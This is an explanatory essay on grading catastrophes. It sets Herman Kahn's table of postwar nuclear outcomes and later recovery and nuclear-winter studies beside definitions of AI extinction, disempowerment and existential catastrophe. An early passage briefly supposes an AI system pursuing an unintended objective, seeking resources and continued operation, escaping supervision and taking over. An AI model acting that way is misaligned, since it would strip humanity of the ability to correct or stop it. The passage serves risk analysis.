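# Degrees of catastrophe: from Herman Kahn's postwar outcomes to AI disaster

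## What separates one catastrophe from another

Research on catastrophic risk covers events that could kill a large part of humanity or end its control over its own affairs, such as nuclear war, pandemics and disasters involving artificial intelligence (AI). People who plan for these events have to decide which outcomes count as different problems. For example, they have to decide whether a nuclear war that kills 20 million people is a different problem from one that kills 100 million, and whether an AI disaster that humanity survives is different from one that causes human extinction.

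The second war kills eighty million more people than the first, so it is plainly worse. But it poses a different planning problem only if people can act beforehand to bring about the less bad outcome instead, or if the two aftermaths require different preparations. Shelters and food stocks are worth buying only if they would leave more people alive in some possible war. If every war would kill everyone, the whole budget should go to prevention. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) covered shelters, fallout and economic recovery in the hope that such measures might lessen the effects of a nuclear attack and, given military victory, leave the United States a reasonable chance of surviving as a nation. Likewise, preparing to recover from an AI disaster makes sense only if some AI disasters would leave people able to recover.

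Herman Kahn (1922–1983) did the most to develop the nuclear version of the question. He was an American physicist who became a strategist at the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's think tank, and advised the Atomic Energy Commission and the federal civil defence office. In 1959 he gave twelve hours of lectures at Princeton, which he turned into the book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He was disputing the belief that any all-out war with thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, would mean mutual annihilation. In a 1959 essay excerpted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, his RAND colleague Albert Wohlstetter called this belief "perhaps the prevalent one" and counted Winston Churchill and the French thinker Raymond Aron among those who held it. Nevil Shute's bestselling novel *On the Beach* had dramatized it for the general public, as the Hoover Institution notes in its account of Kahn's book.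 Kahn (1959) replied in *How Many Can Be Saved* that a thermonuclear war would be an unprecedented catastrophe in some ways but still a limited one, and that the limits might depend sharply on what a country had done before the war. He also thought the belief was itself harmful. *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn 1962) argues that people who assume the worst is inevitable prepare badly because they see no use in preparing, and that they feel pushed towards either preventive war or conceding too much.

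Public debate about AI has similarly neglected the outcomes between the extremes. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger found that it focused mostly on mild harms such as unemployment and on extinction by a superintelligent machine fixated on a random goal. They identified several dozen distinct scenarios of global catastrophe.

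An AI system could contribute to harm on this scale through misuse, loss of control or a gradual transfer of decisions, and none of these requires the system to hate people. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. This could happen if a capable system pursued an objective its designers never meant to give it, since more resources and continued operation would help with almost any objective. If such systems gained decisive power over the world, the result would be an AI takeover. In a gradual transfer, institutions such as ministries, banks and armies hand more decisions to automated systems because the systems do the work better. There is no single failure and each handover looks reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could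 object or take the work back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses all these routes and treats them as conditional. Many of the scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, and evidence for one step, such as a system escaping supervision, is not evidence for the steps that would have to follow.

### The terms

A *survivable catastrophe* is mass death or collapse after which humans remain, keep or can regain control of their affairs, and can rebuild. A large Soviet attack on American military and economic targets is a plausible example. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Senate, judged it quite probable that some people would live through such an attack. It also judged that even a few million survivors could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favourable circumstances. "Survivable"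 here refers to humanity as a whole. Any particular person might die, and the study considered people in cities less likely to survive than people in the countryside.

*Extinction* is the death of every human being. Kahn's book includes a nuclear example, the Doomsday Machine, an imaginary device that Time described as a weapon "whose purpose is to end all human life". An event that killed billions would not count as extinction if some people survived. People live far apart and in very different conditions, and some depend much less than others on power grids and supermarkets. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain how the last survivors would die, as well as the people in cities.

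*Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its own future, whether or not many people die. It is permanent if there is no realistic way back. If the gradual transfer of decisions were completed, parliaments might still meet and pass laws while nobody had any practical way to change the goals of the systems running the economy. Ordinary delegation is not disempowerment, because people keep the power to take their decisions back.

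*Existential catastrophe* means extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the category this widely in 2002. So the term does not name one more outcome alongside the others. It covers extinction, and it covers disempowerment when that is permanent and drastic. It also takes in a collapse whose survivors can never rebuild, which is why "some people lived" is not enough to make a catastrophe survivable in the sense used here. Sienicki and Sienicki write the category as a union of events:

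E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency

Here E_bio is biological extinction, E_civ is the permanent loss of the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization, and E_agency is the permanent loss of meaningful human influence. These events can overlap, since survivors of an irreversible collapse might also be disempowered, so the probability of existential catastrophe, E, can't be found by adding up their probabilities. Existential catastrophe is at least as likely as extinction, and possibly much more likely. Two forecasters could both give it a 5 per cent chance while one had extinction in mind and the other put nearly all of that probability on disempowerment.

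These definitions count extinction as existential on the assumption that no successors, biological or otherwise, would carry on whatever was valuable in humanity's prospects. They also count disempowerment, which requires a view about whose influence matters, and which kinds. Writers also draw the boundaries differently. Turchin and Denkenberger define a catastrophic AI outcome as human extinction or the end of civilization, which excludes a prosperous, populous world that people no longer control.

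### Deaths, years and permanence

The number of deaths is the most familiar scale for ranking catastrophes. Kahn used it when he asked whether his readers would accept putting 500 million lives at risk, or even a billion, but not three billion. Three billion was roughly the world's population at the time, so he was in effect asking whether extinction differs from the smaller losses. John Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a digest of the strategist's books, reports Kahn's opinion that the American public found it hard to distinguish 2 million deaths from 100 million in the early 1950s but had learned to do so by the end of the decade.

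Outcomes also differ in how long recovery takes. Kahn measured this by recuperation time, the years an economy needs to regain its prewar level. His historical example was the Soviet Union, which lost most of its military and a third of its wealth in the Second World War, while Germany occupied territory with 40 per cent of Soviet people and industry. By his account, the country rebuilt in six years. Recuperation time reflects damage that a death toll leaves out, since two wars could kill the same number of people but only one might destroy a country's railways and refineries. But it does not measure the loss of life, which is permanent even if production recovers.

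The Office of Technology Assessment thought recovery from a large attack would depend on whether enough people and resources survived and, separately, on whether the survivors could organize themselves. Their ability to organize is hard to predict. An engineer can begin to estimate the physical damage from maps and blast data, but these are little help in predicting whether anyone would accept the currency or obey the government.

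A third way to rank outcomes is by whether recovery is possible at all. This differs from recuperation time, because a collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will, and that a low estimated chance of recovery is still only an estimate. Historians can count deaths and, eventually, the years a recovery took, but nobody can observe that a society will never recover. A claim that a loss is permanent therefore has to rest on an explanation of what prevents recovery.

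These scales can put the same two outcomes in opposite orders. A nuclear war might kill 100 million people but leave survivors who keep their governments and regain their prewar output in thirty years. A permanent loss of control to AI might kill nobody, and the factories might keep running and incomes even rise, but people would never again decide what the AI systems around them are for. The war is far worse when ranked by deaths, which puts the loss of control at the bottom of the list, but a ranking by permanence puts the loss of control near extinction and the war far below it. Kahn's measure, recuperation time, gives the war thirty years and the loss of control zero, because output never fell. If recuperation meant regaining control instead, the loss of control would last forever.

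The disagreement carries over into any attempt to add up the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome into two parts. Write C for an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilization, and Q for the chance that humanity, given such a catastrophe, still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Then

P(existential) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without C)

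They attach no numbers to this, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose the chance of the catastrophe is 10 per cent and Q is 90 per cent. The route through catastrophe then adds 1 percentage point to the chance of permanent disempowerment. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without a prior catastrophe, the total is 3 per cent, and someone watching for mass death would miss two thirds of the risk. Better preparations for recovery might raise Q to 95 per cent, which would halve the contribution from catastrophe to 0.5 points but leave the other 2 points unchanged. With other numbers, most of the risk could come through catastrophe instead.

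### Three positions

Analysts of AI risk can divide outcomes in several ways, and there is a serious case for three of them. They can grade all the outcomes, for instance by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun), so that each grade gets its own preparations. They can keep extinction at the centre, on the view that the death of everyone differs in kind from any disaster that leaves people alive to carry on. Or they can draw the main line at permanent loss of control, on the view that people's ability to correct their course matters most, however many of them have died.

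## Kahn's argument that postwar outcomes can be told apart

Kahn put his case into a seven-row table, "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", near the start of *On Thermonuclear War*. Each row pairs a number of American dead with a recuperation time. The right-hand column below is an addition to Kahn's table and divides the recuperation time in years by the millions of dead.

| Deaths | Recuperation time | Years per million dead |
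|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 year | 0.50 |
| 5 million | 2 years | 0.40 |
| 10 million | 5 years | 0.50 |
| 20 million | 10 years | 0.50 |
| 40 million | 20 years | 0.50 |
| 80 million | 50 years | 0.63 |
| 160 million | 100 years | 0.63 |

Kahn concedes in the title that every row is a tragedy, and he claimed only that the tragedies differ. About 180 million people lived in the United States in 1960, so nearly everyone survives in the first row and about one American in nine survives in the last. Alongside the figures, he asked whether the survivors will envy the dead, a question he used again as a chapter title. His answer was no, according to *Nuclear Philosopher*, the Washington Examiner's review of a biography of Kahn. He thought that a country with adequate preparations could still expect "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors and their descendants". The answer might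 be different for a country that had prepared badly.

### The arithmetic of the table

If shelters and evacuation plans cut the American deaths in a war from 80 million to 40 million, they would save 40 million people, twenty times the death toll in the first row of Kahn's table. The economy would return to its prewar level in 20 years instead of 50. But 40 million people, more than a fifth of the country, would still die, and that horror makes the gain hard to see. Kahn said that the public of the early 1950s could hardly tell 2 million deaths from 100 million, a range that covers six of his seven rows.

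From the top of the table to the bottom, deaths rise 80-fold and recuperation times rise 100-fold, so each million deaths adds roughly half a year throughout. The small variation in that rate probably means nothing, because Kahn's recuperation times (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100) follow the usual series of round numbers found on coins and banknotes. If you take half a year per million dead and round each result to the nearest number in that series, you get every row of his table. The table therefore looks like a set of rough magnitudes rather than the results of seven separate calculations.

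Because the ratio is so steady, the table also has no number of deaths beyond which recovery suddenly becomes far slower or impossible. This is a strong assumption, especially in the last row. Going from 80 million to 160 million dead leaves about 20 million survivors instead of 100 million. A fifth as many people would have to run the farms, railways and hospitals, yet recuperation takes only twice as long.

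Physical destruction adds up fairly smoothly. Frank Shelton, technical director of the Pentagon's Defense Atomic Support Agency, told Congress in June 1959 that the total damage to the country from blast, heat and the first burst of radiation is essentially the sum of the damage at each target (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, 1959). Recovery need not add up in the same way. If a war destroys half the refineries, the other half can keep some tractors and trucks running, but if it destroys all of them, undamaged farms may fail too.

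If there were a cliff at 60 million dead, beyond which a country never rebuilt, the last two rows of Kahn's table would have no recuperation time. Reducing deaths from 160 million to 80 million would spare 80 million people in the war itself, but the country would still never recover. Reducing them from 80 million to 40 million would matter much more than it does in the table, because it would decide whether the country recovered. Grading outcomes would still be useful, but there would be fewer grades, and one boundary would matter more than the rest. Later research on recovery and nuclear winter bears on whether such a cliff exists.

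Kahn's historical example, the Soviet Union's six-year recovery from the Second World War, fits the table's upper half. Historians now usually put Soviet deaths at about 27 million, which means a little over 0.2 years of recovery per million deaths. Kahn's table gives about twice as long. But the Soviet Union took its losses over four years, while factories out of German reach went on producing, whereas a nuclear attack would do most of its damage in hours or days. The Soviet case also isn't evidence of how a country would recover after losing almost half its people, let alone eight ninths of them.

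### From the table to a policy

The argument that Kahn built on these figures has four steps:

1. Thermonuclear wars could end in very different ways.
2. People who think only of "peace" and "annihilation" cannot see the differences.
3. What a country does before a war helps to decide which ending it gets.
4. Each ending therefore deserves its own analysis, and the analysis has to come before the war.

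The Hoover Institution summarizes Kahn's starting point with his phrase "disasters come in very different sizes". The destruction a nuclear weapon causes, like that of any other weapon, depends on how the attacker uses it and how the people under attack defend themselves.

His favourite example of the thinking he opposed was the Mainau Declaration of 1955, in which fifty-two Nobel laureates warned that nations which did not renounce force would "cease to exist". Kahn pointed out that the sentence does not distinguish between attackers and defenders, neutral countries and those at war, or the northern and southern hemispheres, and that it gives no degree of damage. It allows only one outcome, so a reader who accepts it has no reason to use a table with seven rows.

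Kahn took the signatories seriously. He told the committee that most of them were scientists who had made or seen calculations that seemed to imply what they wrote, or who thought they had. In the book, he even granted that people who believed in recovery would often have trouble documenting their case to a technical audience. He thought either side could be right, and that only detailed work on the effects of particular wars would settle the question.

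Kahn also called the belief in annihilation comforting, because it offered hope that the violence of nuclear war would itself prevent one. The belief also justified spending less on defense. In the opening chapter of his book, Kahn ranks the military postures a country might adopt by their ability to wage a general war. Near the bottom is Minimum Deterrence, the view that no sane government would attack a country that has enough hydrogen bombs. Higher postures add insurance, including insurance in case deterrence fails. That insurance would be useless if every war ended in annihilation, but anyone who accepts Kahn's table of postwar outcomes has to ask how much each improvement costs.

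Kahn's claim that preparations decide the postwar outcome covered more than shelters. He asked the committee to imagine that the Soviet Union suffered an attack about as large as the one the hearings had assumed against the United States. If the Soviet government had made "very modest preparations", he said, the country would not suffer a great deal of damage, provided that it could move its civilians to places safe from fallout. How a government bases its own weapons can also alter the attack itself. In Wohlstetter's summary, Kahn noted that an enemy aiming at bomber bases would explode its weapons in the air, which does far less collateral damage than the ground bursts needed to destroy missile silos.

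In his 1959 article, Kahn argued that for the next ten or fifteen years, and perhaps for much longer, feasible military and nonmilitary measures could come "pretty close to preserving a reasonable semblance of our prewar society". This claim is about the United States, with particular defences against the Soviet weapons of a particular period, and not about whether societies in general survive nuclear wars.

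Kahn also defended using numbers to describe uncertain outcomes. In a passage that Wohlstetter quotes, he wrote that people are right to be suspicious of calculations, but that arguments without numbers can mislead just as badly. He thought numbers were the only way to communicate even an intuition accurately, and he used words such as "about" and "might" throughout the book so that nobody would mistake the numbers for certainties. The table's figures are best read as rough estimates, but a claim such as "forty million dead and twenty years" is still definite enough to dispute, unlike "unimaginable destruction".

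### Shelters, evacuation and surviving industry

Kahn's argument drew on the RAND study of non-military defence, which he led and RAND paid for itself. Shelters make sense because of the way fallout decays. Fallout is radioactive debris that a bomb sucks up from the ground and that drifts downwind. Shelton told the committee that someone ten miles downwind of a large ground burst would have about half an hour before fallout began to arrive. By the end of the first hour, radiation outdoors would reach some 3,000 roentgens (an old unit of radiation exposure) an hour, and fifteen minutes of that would probably be fatal.

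But the intensity of the radiation falls fast. Seven hours after the explosion it is a tenth of what it was at one hour, after two days a hundredth, after two weeks a thousandth, and after three months a ten-thousandth. In Shelton's example, the 3,000 roentgens an hour would fall to about 30 after two days and about 3 after two weeks. A quarter of an hour outdoors would then deliver less than one roentgen, compared with a lethal 750 at the peak. So a family that can stay behind enough earth or concrete for two weeks, with food and water, may live through fallout that kills an unsheltered family next door.

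Heat is easier still to block, at least in principle. A ten-megaton bomb could cause blistering burns on bare skin 25 miles away, but Shelton said that any opaque material between a person and the bomb would greatly reduce the hazard. Blast is harder to escape. The same bomb would bring down brick apartment houses within seven miles, and people that close would need a far stronger shelter or would have to leave before the attack. This is why Kahn cared about evacuation. Evacuation needs warning time, so it would help much more in a war that followed a long crisis than in a surprise attack.

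Survivors of an attack still face a period of recuperation, and its length depends largely on which parts of the economy are left. In the book Kahn divided the United States into an "A country" of the largest cities and a "B country" of smaller towns and countryside. He argued that the B country could survive the loss of the A country and rebuild it. He also wanted to protect some industry in advance. The Washington Examiner's review of Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's biography of Kahn mentions underground factories, and caverns in which New Yorkers could ride out an attack. It quotes an imaginary exchange in which a president objects that a war would destroy almost all American cities, and is told that the country has "built some spares". Ghamari-Tabrizi found these plans far-fetched, and the reviewer thought her judgment reasonable.

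Kahn (1958), in *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities*, also proposed a more modest programme for the government to start with, costing around $500 million. Invented numbers can illustrate why he might have thought this a bargain. If the programme saved only one million people, and only in a war that had a 1 per cent chance of happening, it would save 10,000 lives on average, at $50,000 each. If it could instead reduce the deaths in that war from 80 million to 40 million, a whole row of the table, the average would be 400,000 lives at $1,250 each.

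Besides saving lives, RAND hoped that effective civil defence would give the United States more freedom of action in its peacetime foreign policy. Kahn reasoned that the country had promised to defend its allies, and that the promise meant little if no provocation could make it accept a Soviet retaliatory blow. He compared that situation to a nonaggression treaty with the Soviet Union in which almost 200 million Americans served as hostages. On this view, shelters would be useful even without a war, because they would make American threats easier to believe.

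### Contaminated food and genetic damage

The table gives the number of dead and the years needed for economic recovery. It has no column for cancer or harm to later generations, which many of Kahn's readers feared more than blast. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) included genetic and postwar medical problems among the risks that leaders might weigh in deciding whether to go to war. He dealt with these problems in his testimony to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

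Most substances in fallout decay quickly, but a few, such as strontium-90, last for years. Strontium-90 chemically resembles calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and ends up in human bones, where it can cause cancer. Kahn described a calculation based on peacetime limits for strontium as persuasive but misleading, because those limits probably should not apply after a war and because the calculation left out everything people would do to reduce the problem.

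His alternative sorted food into four grades according to how much strontium it would leave in the body. Food A, reserved for children and pregnant women, would keep children at or below 50 to 100 strontium units (one unit is a trillionth of a curie per gram of calcium). Food B could be about ten times as contaminated and would be expensive, but anyone could buy it. Food C, another ten times worse, would be cheap and also open to everyone, though preferably adults would eat most of it. Food D would be ten times worse again, and the government would restrict it to people over 40 or 50, because their bones absorb little strontium and the cancer takes twenty or thirty years to develop, so that, as Kahn put it, they would die of something else first. He estimated that food C would give the bones about 20 roentgens a year and would probably shorten life by less than a year. He said that he was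 not a doctor and was offering these standards only for discussion.

Iodine-131, another contaminant, collects in milk but loses half its radioactivity every eight days. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post sympathetic to Kahn, describes two remedies: keeping the cows on stored winter feed, or turning the milk into powder and storing it while the iodine decays. After eighty days only about a thousandth of the iodine remains.

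The scheme ties economic recovery to how much contamination people will accept in their food, callous as that sounds. Kahn told the committee that recovery would not be quick if people refused food with even a microcurie or so of strontium-90 per kilogram of calcium, roughly the upper limit for food B. They would either go short of food or divert effort from rebuilding to finding clean food. He expected the worst of the problem to last three to five years, until farming adjusted and clean regions took over the production of foods such as milk.

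So the recuperation times in the table depend partly on what frightened people will agree to eat, which Kahn knew was a weak point. When a senior official of the Atomic Energy Commission asked him about the price difference between food B and food C, Kahn guessed five or ten cents a quart. The official thought it would have to be at least fifty dollars. Kahn wanted the government to set the standards and print the handbooks in peacetime, after a proper debate, because citizens who first heard of them after an attack would assume the government was calling the food safe only because it had nothing else to give them.

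Kahn's reasoning about genetic damage is less comfortable. Carbon-14, which nuclear explosions also produce, would still be harming people 10,000 years after the war. Kahn agreed that this was horrible to think about, but argued that the slowness makes it bearable. If carbon-14 released all its radiation within about twenty years, a really big war would expose a single generation to thousands of roentgens, and nobody could face such a war. With the radiation spread over 10,000 years, the dose in any one year would be about 500 times smaller.

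This addresses whether society could carry on, but not how many people the war would harm in total. A small dose to each of 400 generations may add up to a great many victims, none of whom had any say in the war, and the table leaves them all out. Someone who gave them full weight would find every row worse than Kahn's figures suggest. The rows would still differ, because a war with more ground bursts leaves more contamination behind.

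### The conditions the argument needs

Kahn's conclusion follows only if the grades are real, people can estimate them in advance, and some measures affect one grade more than another. The same conditions apply to grading AI catastrophes.

The grades are real only if wars can end with middling losses. If every large war reached the table's last row, or if hidden damage brought it there a few years later, the middle rows would describe no lasting outcome. Kahn believed that middling losses were possible in 1959 but not that they always would be, so the table has to be rechecked over time. He told the committee that a war in 2000, or even in 1975, might be almost as cataclysmic as the laureates had claimed, and that within his listeners' lifetimes people might be able to blow the world to pieces. Friends had advised him to stop saying that countries could survive such wars, since he might be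 out of date in ten or twenty years and the public would take that long to change its mind. He replied that nobody could reach 1975 without first getting through 1960 and 1965.

Estimating the grades in advance is harder than defining them. Kahn said that no "conservation theorem" guaranteed a country would get through a war. Showing that it would took data and calculations, and he found it frightening to depend on theory when even bridges sometimes fall down. He used strontium as an example of how badly an estimate could go, and said of that case, "We were just lucky, so to speak." Before the weapons tests in the Pacific and the Arctic, he said, scientists would probably have predicted about ten times too much strontium in people's bones. A cautious planner would have added another factor of ten for safety, and so expected a problem a hundred times worse than the real one. The planner would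 then have been discussing whether to abandon farming rather than how to grade milk.

The lower rows of the table differ by a factor of two. If an estimate may be ten times too high or too low, it can't be used to distinguish 20 million dead from 160 million. Kahn also wrote that nobody could predict the results of a missile attack mathematically, even with tested missiles, or accurately calculate how extreme the variations might be. He argued in defence that the wars discussed at the hearings left a large margin of safety, so the country would survive even if the estimates were quite badly wrong. That argument is better support for the claim that the country would survive than for any particular row of the table.

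But planners may not need to know the exact row. To choose between two shelter programmes, they need to know which would save more people in the same attack, and an error about the attack's size may affect both estimates similarly. Kahn did not claim that the research was finished. He estimated that answering just some of the relevant questions would cost $200 million, two fifths of what he had requested a year earlier to start the whole programme.

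Finally, there must be measures that affect some grades of catastrophe more than others. Food grading, for example, would matter little in a war with hardly any fallout and could do nothing for people who had already received 3,000 roentgens, but between these extremes it might save many lives and shorten recovery by some years. If a government could change only the chance of war, the table would show how much prevention was worth but give no other guidance on what to buy.

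The expected loss of life is the chance of war multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With a 10 per cent chance and 80 million dead, that is 8 million lives. Halving either the chance or the deaths brings it down to 4 million. But shelters that halved the deaths might also change the chance of war. If they made a country bold enough to double that chance to 20 per cent, the expected loss would be 20 per cent of 40 million, which is 8 million again.

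Kahn wanted shelters partly so that the United States could stand firmer in a crisis, so this possibility concerns a central part of his programme. He replied that weakness is dangerous too. He reminded the committee of the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler because they were not ready to fight. He also argued in print that an aggressor who knows the other side cannot face a war will keep pushing. He thought a war might also start by accident, in which case shelters would matter much more than firmness.

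## How Kahn's grades fared against later evidence

Kahn gave every war in his table a recuperation time, so all seven rows end in recovery, even the one in which eight Americans in nine die. Three years after his book came out, RAND published Sidney Winter's *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963), a study of the conditions under which recovery might fail. The study defines a viable postwar economy as one that can support its population, maintain its buildings and machines, and meet the country's other urgent needs, and can keep doing so without relying on stored goods that will run out.

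Winter worked out limits on what people could produce with the resources and technology that survived. He did not forecast what they would produce under any particular government. He also tentatively judged how large an attack would make viability unlikely, assuming that nobody had prepared for it.

### Recovery as a race

The Office of Technology Assessment used the same idea of viability in 1979 and described the aftermath of a large attack as a race to restore production before prewar stocks ran out. Survivors would live on those stocks at first while they tried to raise production to match what they consumed plus what wore out. If they succeeded in time, recovery could begin; otherwise each year would be poorer than the last.

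An example with invented numbers shows why the race has a threshold. Suppose a country needs 100 units of goods a year to feed its people and replace worn-out equipment. It comes out of the war with stocks of 120 units and enough industry to make 40 units in the first year. It can raise annual production by 20 units each year as long as its workers eat and its machines get repaired. The shortfall is 60 units in the first year, 40 in the second and 20 in the third, which uses up the stocks exactly. In the fourth year production reaches 100 units, enough to meet the country's needs without stocks.

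Now suppose the attack does slightly more damage, so production starts at 35 units instead of 40. The shortfalls are 65, 45 and 25, so the stocks run out during the third year. Production then begins to fall, because hungry workers produce less and broken machines go unrepaired. The slightly larger attack has turned recovery into decline, whereas on a smooth scale it would only have made recovery slightly slower.

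Real people would ration, improvise and move, so the threshold would be less sharp than in the example. It also may not be a point of no return. The Office of Technology Assessment expected a downward spiral to stop somewhere, though by then the United States might have returned to "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages". Kahn's table has no row for such a dreadful outcome with survivors.

The threshold also affects how much preparations help. If the country in the second example had stored 140 units instead of 120, it would have narrowly recovered. The same 20 units would have made little difference to the country that started at 40, which was going to recover anyway, and would not have saved one that started at 10. Kahn's steady rate of half a year per million dead suggests that each addition to a country's preparations improves its recovery by a similar amount. If Winter is right,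 most of the benefit comes in wars near the threshold, so a planner needs to know where the threshold is to judge the value of preparing.

### Recoveries in the historical record

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, compared the resources likely to survive a nuclear war with the needs of the survivors. He expected a period of privation but concluded that the historical record did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery.

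He had surveyed that record for the US Air Force two years earlier, and he returned to it in an article for Econlib, an online economics library. One of his cases was Hamburg, where fire-bomb raids in the summer of 1943 destroyed about half the buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3 per cent of those at risk. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate within days. The central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months the city had regained 80 per cent of its former productivity.

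But Hamburg could draw on help from the rest of Germany, and about half the survivors left the city. Hirshleifer distinguished disasters that strike a community from those that strike a whole society. Outside help arrives after a flood or an air raid, but a revolution, a great famine or a total defeat threatens the arrangements that would have sent it. A general nuclear war would be a disaster of the second kind, so Hamburg is weak evidence about it. Such a war would also kill far more people for each building it ruined than the bombing of Hamburg did.

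Hirshleifer's society-wide cases were less encouraging but still ended in recovery. Between 1917 and 1921 the Bolsheviks tried to run Russia without markets and seized crops from the peasants. The populations of Moscow and Petrograd fell by more than half. Industrial output in 1920 was 20.4 per cent of its 1913 level, according to *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023), an account of Hirshleifer's work from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank. In 1921 the government let people trade again. By 1923, according to the same account, industrial output was 75 per cent above its 1920 level, which was still only about 36 per cent of its 1913 level.

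Hirshleifer thought such collapses followed a pattern. War makes food scarce, and the government caps food prices to keep the cities calm. Farmers then send less food to town. City people barter, travel to farms or move away, and industrial production drops. If the government starts taking crops by force, farming itself may break down. West Germany partly followed this pattern after 1945, and in April 1947 the authorized ration was 1,040 calories a day. After a currency reform and the end of most price controls in 1948, goods reappeared in the shops almost at once.

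This is a partial answer to the threshold argument. The spiral was real in these cases, but bad policy had caused much of it, and better policy reversed it. Winter's limits differ because no reform can fuel tractors once the refineries are gone. A country could therefore fail to recover because it lacks the means or because it organizes them badly, and most historical examples are of the second kind.

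Hirshleifer noted that successful recovery is by no means universal, citing the Maya, ancient Crete and the centuries after the fall of Rome. In a passage that the Fraser Institute quotes, he wrote that nobody can prove social breakdown will never follow a disaster, least of all a nuclear war.

Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979) reached a similar position in *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, a study for the Federal Emergency Management Agency that drew on 369 earlier reports and more than forty meetings with specialists. They examined six possible obstacles to recovery: shortages of basic necessities, epidemics, economic breakdown, delayed radiation effects, ecological damage and genetic damage. They concluded that years of research had revealed no single factor that would prevent recovery, but that there was also no way to prove that the country would recover.

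Even if none of the six obstacles could prevent recovery alone, two or three together might. Food shortages would leave people less able to resist epidemics, and sick workers would be slower to restore production. Greene and colleagues left panic and political collapse off their list because they found the evidence for them unconvincing, yet they named human behaviour and political disorganization among the main unanswered questions. Civil defence officials spent a little over $17 million on recovery research between 1963 and 1973, less than a tenth of what Kahn had thought necessary.

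### What the 1979 assessment could calculate

The Office of Technology Assessment studied for the Senate what nuclear wars of different sizes would do, and its study is the nearest thing to a professional check on Kahn's table. It considered four hypothetical attacks, each launched by the Soviet Union in one version and by the United States in another.

| Attack | American deaths | Soviet deaths |
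|---|---|---|
| One city, Detroit or Leningrad | 220,000 to 2.5 million, across both cities and all the weapons considered | See American column |
| Oil refineries, with ten missiles or bombers | About 5 million | About 1 million |
| Nuclear forces (missile silos, bomber and submarine bases) | Under 1% to 11% of the population, or up to about 20 million | Under 1% to 5%, or more than 10 million at worst |
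| Military and economic targets, with much of the arsenal | 35% to 77%, or 70 to 160 million | 20% to 40% |

The figures for the two largest attacks cover only the first thirty days. They come from US government calculations that made different assumptions about where people would be, how well they would shelter and, to a lesser extent, what the attacker would target. For an attack on nuclear forces alone, the American estimates range from less than about 2 million to about 20 million, which covers the first four rows of Kahn's table. The estimates for the largest attack range from a little below his 80-million row to his last row, 160 million. So even an analyst who knew what kind of attack was coming could not have said which row the country would end up in.

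However, even the most pessimistic estimate for an attack on nuclear forces is far below the most optimistic one for a general attack. These estimates support two or three broad grades, but not Kahn's seven.

The refinery attack raises another problem, because Kahn's table ties each death toll to one recovery time. With about 5 million American dead, the attack falls in the second row, where Kahn expected recovery in two years. But it would destroy 64 per cent of American refining capacity, and some industries would largely disappear for lack of fuel. An attack on nuclear forces might kill four times as many people and do less lasting harm to the economy. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that viability "would not be at issue" after such an attack, but it could not say whether the country would achieve viability after a general attack. Deaths and recuperation time therefore need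 separate columns that can vary independently.

Half or more of the deaths may come after the first month. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if the Soviet economy failed to reach viability after a general attack, that failure could kill as many Soviet citizens as the attack did.

According to the study, the effects that nobody could calculate were at least as important as those that analysts had tried to calculate. Some were certain to happen but had no known size, such as fires, disease and shortages of medical care. Others, such as political disintegration or irreversible ecological change, might not happen at all, and nobody could estimate their likelihood. Military planners tended to leave out fire because its spread depends on the weather and on how buildings are constructed, while blast damage is fairly predictable. A cautious planner who wanted to be sure of destroying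 a target therefore counted only the blast.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is the climate cooling and crop failure caused by soot from cities burning after a nuclear war. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) explained the idea to readers of *Foreign Affairs* in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, shortly after he and four colleagues had announced it.

Bombs that explode above cities set them on fire, and burning cities give off huge amounts of black, oily smoke. Most smoke stays in the lower atmosphere, where rain washes it out fairly soon. But the rising air in a firestorm may carry soot above the rain into the stratosphere, where fine particles typically take about a year to fall. The soot absorbs sunlight, heating the air around it and leaving the ground below dark and cold. Winds spread it around the hemisphere, and Sagan expected some of it to cross the equator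 within weeks.

Crops are very sensitive to cold. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 lowered the average global temperature by only about 1°C, yet 1816 became known in Europe and North America as the year without a summer. Sagan reported that another 1°C of cooling would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that 12 to 15°C would eliminate wheat and corn in the United States even if every farm and road were intact. Grain exports would stop, and countries that depend on them would go hungry. Once the soot cleared, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground because the explosions would have damaged the ozone layer.

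If a nuclear winter followed the war, a family that had waited out the fallout in one of Kahn's shelters would emerge at the start of a famine. Sagan asked what good it would do to emerge after six or nine months if farming had collapsed. Survival would depend much more on stored food than Kahn assumed, and a basement with two weeks' supplies would be somewhat less useful than he thought.

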